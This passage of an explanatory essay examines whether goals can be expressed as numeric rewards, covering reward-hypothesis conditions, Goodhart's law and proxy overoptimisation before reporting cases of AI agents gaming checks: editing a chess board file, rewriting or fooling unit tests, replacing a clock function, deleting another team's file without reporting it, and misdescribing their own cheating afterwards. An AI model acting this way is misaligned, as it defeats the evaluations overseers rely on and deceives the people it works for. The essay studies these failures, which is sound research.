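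Bowling and colleagues test independence by imagining someone who prefers an apple to a banana. Two equally weighted coins both give chocolate on tails. On heads, one gives an apple and the other a banana. Independence requires this person to prefer the apple coin. Many sensible people break the condition when large sums are at stake, even though it seems hard to dispute, in a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the usual version, they prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 *u*($1m) > 0.10 *u*($5m) and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

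Some theorists call this pattern an error that people should correct. Others say that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is a different outcome from getting nothing after a long shot, because it is worse. That makes the choices consistent with independence, but if we may always redescribe the outcomes after seeing the choices, no choice could count against independence.

Continuity fails if some outcome is infinitely bad. Suppose a planner would not accept even the smallest risk of a dam bursting in exchange for cheaper electricity. Then no gamble between cheap electricity and a burst dam is exactly as good as expensive electricity, because any chance of a burst makes the gamble worse and no chance makes it better. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that preferences like these need a reward made of two numbers. The agent compares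 policies first by their probability of avoiding the disaster and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties.

A single number can often reproduce a ranking that puts avoiding disaster first and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. With finitely many policies, there is a smallest nonzero difference *δ* between their probabilities of disaster and a largest difference *M* between their ordinary rewards. A penalty for disaster larger than *M*/*δ* then gives the same ranking. If *M* is 100 and *δ* is one in a million, the penalty must exceed 100 million. But a designer who doesn't know the environment can't work out how large the penalty must be. Few people put avoiding disaster absolutely first, since most will drive to the shops for a small benefit despite a small chance of dying on the way.

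The condition on time fails when an earlier event reverses a later preference. Someone who has had no lunch may prefer fish to pasta for dinner, but prefer pasta if they had fish for lunch. Having fish for lunch changes the value of fish minus the value of pasta from positive to negative, which multiplying by a factor from 0 to 1 can't do.

A reward still exists here if it can depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues set the reward for each event equal to the change in utility that the event brings. These changes add up to the utility of the complete history, so the other four conditions are enough. But computing this reward may require remembering everything that has happened, which a limited agent or observer may be unable to do. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for preferences that depend on the full history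 to have a recursive form, so that one can evaluate them one step at a time.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what came before. (Some versions also let it depend on the next state.) Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must choose a reward that will lead an agent, Bob, to do it. Alice can define the task in three ways:

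- as a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
- as an ordering of policies, for example into great, good and bad ones;
- as an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Alice might rank reaching the goal safely within thirty steps above reaching it later.

They prove that each kind includes tasks that, in some environments, no Markov reward expresses.

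Consider the task "take the same action everywhere, whichever it is". Suppose Bob passes through two states, one after the other, and can go left or right in each. Going left earns *a*<sub>1</sub> in the opening state and *a*<sub>2</sub> in the next, while going right earns *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>. The four policies have these totals:

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| left, left | *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> |
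| right, right | *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> |
| left, right | *a*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> |
| right, left | *b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> |

The totals of the two constant policies add up to *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>, and so do the totals of the two mixed ones. If both constant policies reach the highest possible total, the mixed policies must reach it too, so all four are optimal and the reward doesn't express the task. Giving the constant policies different totals doesn't help, because they still can't both beat both mixed policies. Discounting later rewards only rescales *a*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>. The same problem arises with more states, because the Markov reward for going left doesn't depend on what Bob did earlier.

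This example covers all three definitions because a set of acceptable policies is an ordering with two ranks, and each policy here produces exactly one trajectory, which has the same total as the policy.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be written as a reward, and the share that could fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real goals are not random sets of policies, so these shares are little evidence of how often a designer would have a goal that cannot be written as a reward.

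The reply is to add Bob's first action to the state, so that the next state has one version for having gone left and another for having gone right. Alice then gives a reward of 1 for repeating the first action and 0 for everything else, so the constant policies earn 1 and the mixed ones earn 0. The reward is Markov again because it depends only on what the current state contains. Bowling and colleagues credit this kind of repair to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*. They trace the original failure to the condition on time, because Bob's first move reverses the preference between the later ones, as the fish at lunch did.

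Memory can require many extra states. If a goal depends on every action in a task of twenty steps with two choices each, the final state may need 2<sup>20</sup> versions, or about a million. This matters less for language models that receive one reward for a complete answer, because the program that computes the reward can read the whole answer.

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks that involve several objectives, aversion to risk, or requirements about what could happen, such as always remaining able to return to the start. Bowling and colleagues accept that Markov rewards have such limits. The two groups disagree mostly about whether preferences that break one of the five conditions, or that need a richer description of the state, count against the hypothesis or only fall outside its scope.

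### Several objectives at once

Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single number is the wrong way to represent an intelligent agent's goals. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and possible harm to people and property. Silver and his co-authors had written in "Reward is Enough" that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum misses some good compromises. Suppose a taxi has three possible policies, which score 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, or 4 for each. If speed has weight *w* and comfort has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the two extreme policies always totals at least 5, so the balanced policy never has the highest total, even though many passengers would prefer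 it.

This objection applies only to weighted sums, which are one way of combining the marks into a single number. Scoring each policy by the lower of its two marks gives 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced policy wins. If speed and comfort build up over a journey, the state must include the running totals, just as it had to include Bob's first action. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that food is worth more to a hungry animal, but hunger can also be part of the state. If a person's preferences meet the five conditions, a single reward can express them, however many things the person cares about.

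Limits on averages are harder to write as a reward. Suppose a taxi must save as much time as possible while keeping within an energy budget on average. A slow route meets the budget exactly and saves no time. A fast route saves ten minutes but overspends by one unit, so the slow route is better. Now suppose each route is combined with a charging trip that saves no time and puts one unit back, and the taxi has an even chance of taking the route or the trip. Both combinations keep within the budget on average, but the one with the fast route saves five minutes on average, so it is better. Adding the same trip to both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude from a similar case that such constrained goals do not always fit their definition of a goal. A critic could fairly object that this definition is too narrow, since people often set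 budgets like this.

Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping objectives separate. An agent that tracks speed and comfort separately can adapt quickly when the passenger's priorities change, and its users can see and correct the trade-off it made. A single total leaves out this information even when it ranks every policy correctly.

### A reward that exists but nobody can write down

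Someone can prove that a reward exists for a goal and still not know how to write it. Vamplew and colleagues observe that describing a squirrel as maximising a reward for "survival" doesn't help an engineer build a signal that would make another agent behave like a squirrel.

The minister's briefing has the same problem. If the minister's preferences among all possible briefings meet all five conditions, a reward exists. If usefulness is all that matters, that reward can be 1 when the minister would find the briefing useful and 0 otherwise. But this only restates the goal. Computing the reward would require the minister's reaction to every draft the agent produces, and no minister has time to read that many.

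Algorithms for constructing rewards still need somebody to settle the preferences first. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that builds a reward from preferences that meet their conditions. Abel and colleagues give algorithms that either build a reward for Alice's task or correctly report that none exists. These are fast relative to the size of the task description, but the description can be enormous. With three actions and four states there are 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 policies to put in order, and with a hundred states there are about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. Alice also has to know which environment Bob will work in, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all.

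People find it hard to state even small parts of their preferences as numbers. Abel and colleagues cite the difficulty of assigning a number to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. And if the minister forms a standard only while reading drafts, as in the cases Fourati and colleagues describe, there is no complete ranking at the start from which to derive a reward.

A goal is numeric only if there is a known procedure for computing success, so a goal can have a reward in the mathematical sense and still be ill-defined. To train an agent on such a goal, developers must either write a substitute reward by hand, which might reward the wrong thing, or train a model to estimate the reward from people's judgments.

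## How a measurable proxy comes apart from the goal

A proxy reward for the minister's briefing might be the number of officials who open the file, or the number of sources the briefing cites. People choose proxies like these because useful briefings have tended to score higher on them. According to Goodhart's law, such a relationship tends to break down once somebody tries to raise the score. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

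The social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem independently of Goodhart and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), before him. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. Such corruption requires someone with a reason to cheat, but Goodhart's law, in its broad modern sense, also covers proxies that fail without anyone cheating.

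### Measured and unmeasured work

Employers knew about this problem long before AI developers did. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described it in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for research. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in "On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B" that the practice can be sensible, because modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals.

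Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model the problem mathematically. A worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. Higher pay for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they could drill whatever the test covered.

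The model supports the opponents in some circumstances. The best contract can be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on the scores, even if the scores are objective and teachers respond strongly to pay. More generally, the harder it is to measure the rest of the job, the weaker the incentive on the measured part should be. Employers can also split the job. One teacher could teach basic skills and be paid by results, while another teaches higher-level thinking for a fixed wage.

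A fixed wage works only if people do a reasonable job without a bonus. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to give every attempt the same reward, which teaches the agent nothing, as with the eight failed programs. Splitting the job works better for AI agents. Developers can train an agent on the checkable parts of a briefing, such as its arithmetic, and leave the choice of subject to an official. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI and notes that the structure of the measure is unusually transparent there, which is an advantage over the workplace.

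In all these cases the employer still wants the original goal and could notice that the measure has failed. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different problem, which he calls value capture. Somebody starts with a rich and subtle aim, enters a setting that offers a simple score for it, and gradually adopts the score as the aim. A person might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring about the step count, even on a day when rest would be healthier. A ministry that counts opened files may come to regard an opened briefing as a useful one. By its new standard nothing has gone wrong, so nobody has a reason to change the measure. But adopting a score isn't always a mistake. Chess players care intensely about winning for an hour and then stop, and Nguyen thinks this temporary clarity is much of what makes games worthwhile.

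### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can fail. They write *G*(*s*) for the true value of a state of the world *s* and *M*(*s*) for its measured value. Someone who can't observe *G* accepts only the states where *M* exceeds a threshold.

Regressional failure happens because selecting for high scores on an imperfect measure also selects for errors that raise those scores. Suppose a coding agent writes fifty versions of a program and keeps the one that runs fastest in a timing test. The timings depend partly on what else the computer is doing, so the chosen version is probably fast, but luck probably improved its timing too, and it will tend to run more slowly when tested again.

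Extremal failure happens when optimisation moves the score outside the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Suppose past briefings cited between two and fifteen sources, and each extra source made a briefing a little better. An agent rewarded for the number of sources might cite three hundred and leave no room for an argument. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation, which estimates values inside the observed range, and extremal failure to extrapolation, which goes beyond it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because a system's behaviour can change sharply as it becomes more powerful.

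Causal failure happens when the agent changes the measure without changing whatever made it track the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers are often long, so length correlates with quality. But a language model that writes its own answers and is rewarded for length can make them longer without adding information. If it could only choose among answers people had already written, picking long ones would still tend to find informative ones.

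Adversarial failure happens when someone with a different goal knows about the proxy and exploits it. If a purchasing agent picks suppliers by their customer reviews, suppliers have a reason to write fake ones. The agent in training can also exploit the proxy, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, an agent rewarded for writing code that passes tests can edit the tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated the models of its time as too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that its findings might not hold for stronger ones.

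These mechanisms often occur together. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional error doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because the highest-scoring option is usually still the best choice when regressional error is the only problem.

### What a high score is worth

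Suppose a program scores draft briefings, and each score *M* is the sum of the draft's true value *V* and an error *X*. Value and error are unrelated, and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A draft that scores 3 may be very good or very lucky. Since value and error vary equally, the best estimate divides the score equally between them, which gives an expected value of 1.5. The general formula is

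E[*V* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × *σ*<sub>V</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>V</sub>² + *σ*<sub>X</sub>²)

where *σ*<sub>V</sub> and *σ*<sub>X</sub> are the two standard deviations. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the same draft would have an expected value of only 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

The score overestimates the value of high-scoring drafts but is still useful for choosing between them. A draft that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, so it is a better choice than the one that scores 3, which has an expected value of 1.5. An agent that writes eight drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one gets an average value of about 1.0, compared with 1.4 if the score had no error and 0 if the agent picked at random. Anyone who knows the two standard deviations can correct the estimate by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* suggests a Bayesian correction of this kind and calls regressional failure the easiest form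 to beat.

But the correction depends on the shape of the error as well as its size. Normal errors have light tails, meaning that very large ones are extraordinarily rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than e<sup>−*tx*</sup> for every positive *t*. One example is an error with the density 2/(π(1 + *x*²)²), which also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the true value normal, we get these expected values:

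| Score | Expected value with normal error | Expected value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With normally distributed errors, a score of 20 almost never occurs, but if it did, value and error would probably contribute about 10 each. With heavy-tailed errors, roughly one draft in 40,000 scores above 20, and nearly all of that score comes from a single very large error. The correlation between score and value across all drafts is 0.71 in both cases, so a developer who checked only the correlation would not see that the highest scores could be mostly error.

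Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose value and error are independent, the average value is finite, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value. Then, as the acceptance threshold rises, the average value of the accepted items returns to the average of all items. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though the result is only as bad as not optimising. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted items grows without limit.

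Developers often penalise a language model for departing from its original behaviour, measuring the difference with KL divergence. This penalty may not help when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model behaves normally except in one answer out of 100,000, where an error gives it a reward of a million. This adds 10 to its average reward, though its answers may be no more useful than before. The penalty can still be close to zero because the model's overall behaviour has hardly changed.

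It's unclear how often real rewards have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models (models that predict human judgments) on 30,000 random texts, and one of them on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They measured the total reward, not the error separately, so the results only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. They also think value and error probably aren't independent in practice, as their reassuring result requires.

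### Harmless and harmful forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. They studied how small a share of options one can safely keep when selecting those with the highest scores. If errors have heavy tails, they warn against keeping a smaller share than √(*ρ*<sup>−2</sup> − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation between score and value. For a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If errors are normally distributed, one can safely be far more selective, and their rough limit for a correlation of 0.99 is about one option in fifty billion.

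El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender, a system that chooses what content to show a user. Its measure of satisfaction underestimated how much past content would change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the measure correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The best version had a true score of 56,539, but the one with the highest measured score had a true score of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this as compelling evidence about real recommenders, since the simulated user is a few lines of mathematics. The simulation does show that picking the version with the highest measured score can yield a nearly worthless one, even when the measure correlates strongly with true satisfaction.

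Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, divide the possible results of ever stronger optimisation into four:

- No Goodhart: the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- Weak: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

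The draft briefings with normally distributed errors are a benign case. Among drafts that score above 3, the correlation between score and value is only about 0.31, because the scores are so close together that errors account for most of the differences in value. But the average value still rises with the threshold. The heavy-tailed case is weak by these definitions, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call it strong because raising the score from 3 to 20 lowers the expected value.

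Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that value and error are independent. If both are normal and the value varies more than the error, the result is benign even when the two are related. With heavy tails, the relationship can matter a great deal. In one example, large errors tend to accompany low values, and optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster there when the error has a lighter tail, so heavier tails are not always worse. A developer also needs to know which kinds of output produce the large errors.

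### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about a proxy that measures some of the things people care about without error and omits the rest. Its example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers care about the sum of all four, but they reward the system only for revenue and engagement because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure.

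All four attributes compete for the user's limited attention and for space on the screen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent this by requiring that the squares of the four numbers add up to at most 100. Suppose the recommender starts with diversity and well-being at 7 and the other two at 1, and no attribute can fall below 0. If it raises revenue and engagement equally and reduces the other two equally, it passes through these states:

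| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy works well at first, and the total rises from 16 to 20. Past that point, each gain in revenue and engagement comes with a larger loss elsewhere, so the total falls. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers the total by almost 2.

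A short proof shows that the omitted attributes end up at their minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed attention to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum. This happens even when the proxy merely omits diversity rather than penalizing it.

A lower value for the omitted attributes need not be a disaster, and in the table the total falls only to 14.14. The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes:

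1. The proxy omits at least one attribute that people care about, and it always rises when an attribute it includes rises.
2. People want more of every attribute, but every attribute uses up a shared resource, so at the limit more of one means less of another.
3. If the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than any level of utility one cares to name.
4. An omitted attribute can fall low enough for the loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
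5. The agent keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Diminishing returns are one reason the third condition might hold. The first million in revenue may keep the service running while the hundredth adds little, yet each further cut to well-being does at least as much harm as the one before. If the other conditions hold, the third is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee a loss of any size, whichever incomplete proxy the designers choose.

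The argument may not apply when any of these conditions fails. Improving one attribute can improve another, as when a bug fix makes a program both faster and more reliable. Many real systems waste resources, so an agent can improve the measured parts for a long time without taking resources from the unmeasured ones. Legal or physical limits keep some attributes from falling below a minimum. Few agents optimise anything to its limit, though this is becoming less reassuring as agents improve.

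The designers could also change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, people can keep it useful by repeatedly choosing for the proxy the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. In the example, revenue and engagement were the right choice at the start because both were so low, but not after the recommender had raised them. If an agent can leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are, every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain, but holding those attributes constant is hard when there are many of them and nobody has listed them.

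### How much optimisation a proxy can bear

Proxies can still be useful despite these results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the four mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce performance on the real goal. For example, the evaluation functions in chess programs have been very good proxies, and developers can play millions of games to test whether a new one wins more often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in a language model's training, but that the correlation breaks down later, when the model produces outputs unlike those used to build the proxy.

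The most pessimistic recent result, from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), is about an extremely capable agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and has to reduce the number of outages while passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, and it edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. A designer can forbid both tricks after discovering them, but can't list every such trick in advance.

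Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about people's preferences the proxy would need for such an agent to be safe. The minimum is

*I* ≥ *D* / *p*

For each outcome, there is some chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. Here *p* is the highest such chance. *D* measures the gap between a safe level of performance and what an arbitrary objective would achieve. If *p* is tiny, the designer must in effect list many alternatives, because most of the outcomes people would like turn out to be unattainable.

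The size of the minimum depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues suggest that identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need to include millions or billions of safe outcomes. But if *p* is one in a million, safe performance is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the comparison level for an arbitrary objective is 0.01, then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical phone photograph contains. Supplying that much information would be easy, but it might not be enough, because the formula gives only a minimum.

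The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. In the grid example, an agent that learned that a blackout on Monday is bad would learn nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. An extended version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. People's preferences surely have more structure than this, so an agent could learn more from each example than the theorem allows.

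The same paper contains a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy to a limited degree does better than not optimising at all. Marklund and colleagues also point out that most recorded cases of reward hacking have been harmless, and that designers could usually fix them by changing the objective.

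In practice, it is hard to notice when optimisation has gone too far. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies models for legal reasoning, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward during training, treating a value near 1 as healthy and a drift towards 0 as a sign of trouble. This could cause false alarms, since the correlation also fades in a benign case where the true value keeps rising. The paper also proposes subtracting the gain in true reward, suitably rescaled, from the gain in the proxy. For the draft briefings, this difference would stay at zero as scores rose if the errors were normally distributed, but would grow if they were heavy-tailed, so it is the better warning.

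Either method requires a reliable estimate of the true reward throughout training. A developer can often get one for a checkable task by running slower, more thorough tests. For the briefing, the only such estimate is the minister's opinion of a few drafts.

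## Cases of AI agents raising the score without doing the task

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on those points, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

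DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards help with the problem of the eight failed programs, because an agent that never finishes the race still gets some feedback. But they can also change which policy is best, as they did in this race.

One kind of shaping reward avoids this. The designer gives every position *s* a number *Φ*(*s*), called its potential, which rises along the course, and rewards each move from *s* to *s*′ with *Φ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*). A boat that goes from a potential of 3 to 5 and back earns +2 and then −2. The rewards for any number of full circles add up to zero, because the boat ends where it began. (If later rewards count for less, the designer multiplies *Φ*(*s*′) by the discount factor.) In CoastRunners, the boat earned points from the targets on every lap and never lost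 them.

### A wrong score, a broken checker and a misread instruction

The CoastRunners program counted the points correctly and the agent was very good at collecting them, but the score was the wrong measure of the goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more recent example, in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The store did have more free space afterwards, but the measure of free space left out the other team's work, much as the recommender's proxy left out diversity and well-being.

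A score can match the goal even though the procedure that computes it is easy to fool. Winning at chess is a clear numeric goal, but Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, showed that a model could corrupt the result. It told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs, by editing the file from which the software read the board position, and never won a game normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs.

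Sometimes the checker works correctly, but the agent gets the answer from somewhere it shouldn't, such as a published solution. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination".

A third possibility is that the agent has misunderstood the request. A person told to win at chess assumes the rules apply, while a model may read "win" as permission to use anything on the computer. If that is the whole explanation, the agent should stop once the instructions plainly prohibit the behaviour.

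OpenAI trained its boat-racing agent directly on the score that the agent exploited. Most of the evidence about language models instead comes from evaluations, where the model is no longer learning and gets no reward for passing. Its habits come from earlier training. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for both situations.

### Tests that an honest agent must fail

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that o3 and other leading models were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks. In one case a model replaced the function that reads the clock to trick the scoring program. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites this case as part of a wider problem: ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish such shortcuts from real solutions, so researchers have to read the records by hand or rely on another model's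 judgment.

Zhong and colleagues built programming tasks that an honest agent can't pass. They took existing tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. If the description implies that a function should return 4, the test requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The instructions give the description priority over the tests and forbid changing the tests, so an agent can pass only by cheating. They made 103 tasks of each version from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and 349 of each from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software. For SWE-bench, they also ran the known correct repair against the altered tests and discarded any task that it passed.

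GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off self-contained problems. Some models rewrote the tests despite being told not to. Others left the tests unchanged but still cheated. One wrote a value that counts as equal to any text the test compares it with, and another wrote a function that counts its calls and returns a different answer the second time.

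On the self-contained problems, the cheating rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with the loosest prompt, which told them to follow the description and pass all the tests. Those two instructions conflicted, so a model that chose the tests might have made an honest guess about which mattered more. But both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when Zhong and colleagues removed the words about passing the tests. With the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

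Misreading the instructions could explain nearly all of GPT-5's cheating on these problems, but it can't easily explain why o3 ignored a direct order to stop in a third of cases. On the software repairs, even GPT-5's cheating rate fell only from 66% to 54% with a stricter prompt.

Zhong and colleagues also found that models cheated less when they could end the task by asking for a person to step in, rather than having to keep submitting until something passed. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

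### Cheating on tasks that have an honest solution

Most programming tasks don't contradict themselves, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its regular cybersecurity evaluations, where a model must find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts any step outside those limits as cheating. AISI tested five models, and all of them tried to cheat. A Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, reports rates ranging from 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs) to 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

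The true rates may be higher, because AISI searched the records with a language model, which may have missed some cases. One of the tasks was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model working on it tried so persistently to find a way round the problem that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Some described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect real misunderstanding. In other cases, the model considered in its written reasoning whether the action would be cheating, then went ahead. Often the reasoning didn't mention this question, so neither questioning a model nor reading its reasoning reliably catches this behavior.

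METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents which attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed to do so mainly to learn how they were scored.

Cheating can make a measurement almost useless. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard software. METR (2026) gives three estimates, depending on what one does with the runs in which the model cheated:

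| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which is probably too harsh, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Discarding those runs seems fairer, but it left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

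### Whether these are only bugs in particular tests

A defender of numeric goals can reply that people caused all of these cases by writing bad tests. On this view, the boat's score should have rewarded finishing, the chess software should have protected its files, and nobody should give an agent contradictory tests, but once people fix such mistakes, the goal is as clear as before.

Fixing evaluations considerably reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating on the software repair tasks almost disappeared. The proof checkers that accepted the Riemann hypothesis show how strong a check can become.

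Most checks are weaker than that, and strengthening them can also hinder honest work. Agents solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable tasks when the tests were hidden. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their success rate on these tasks and stopped them from rewriting tests, but it didn't stop tricks such as the value that equals any text. Letting agents submit several times and get feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary repairs from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

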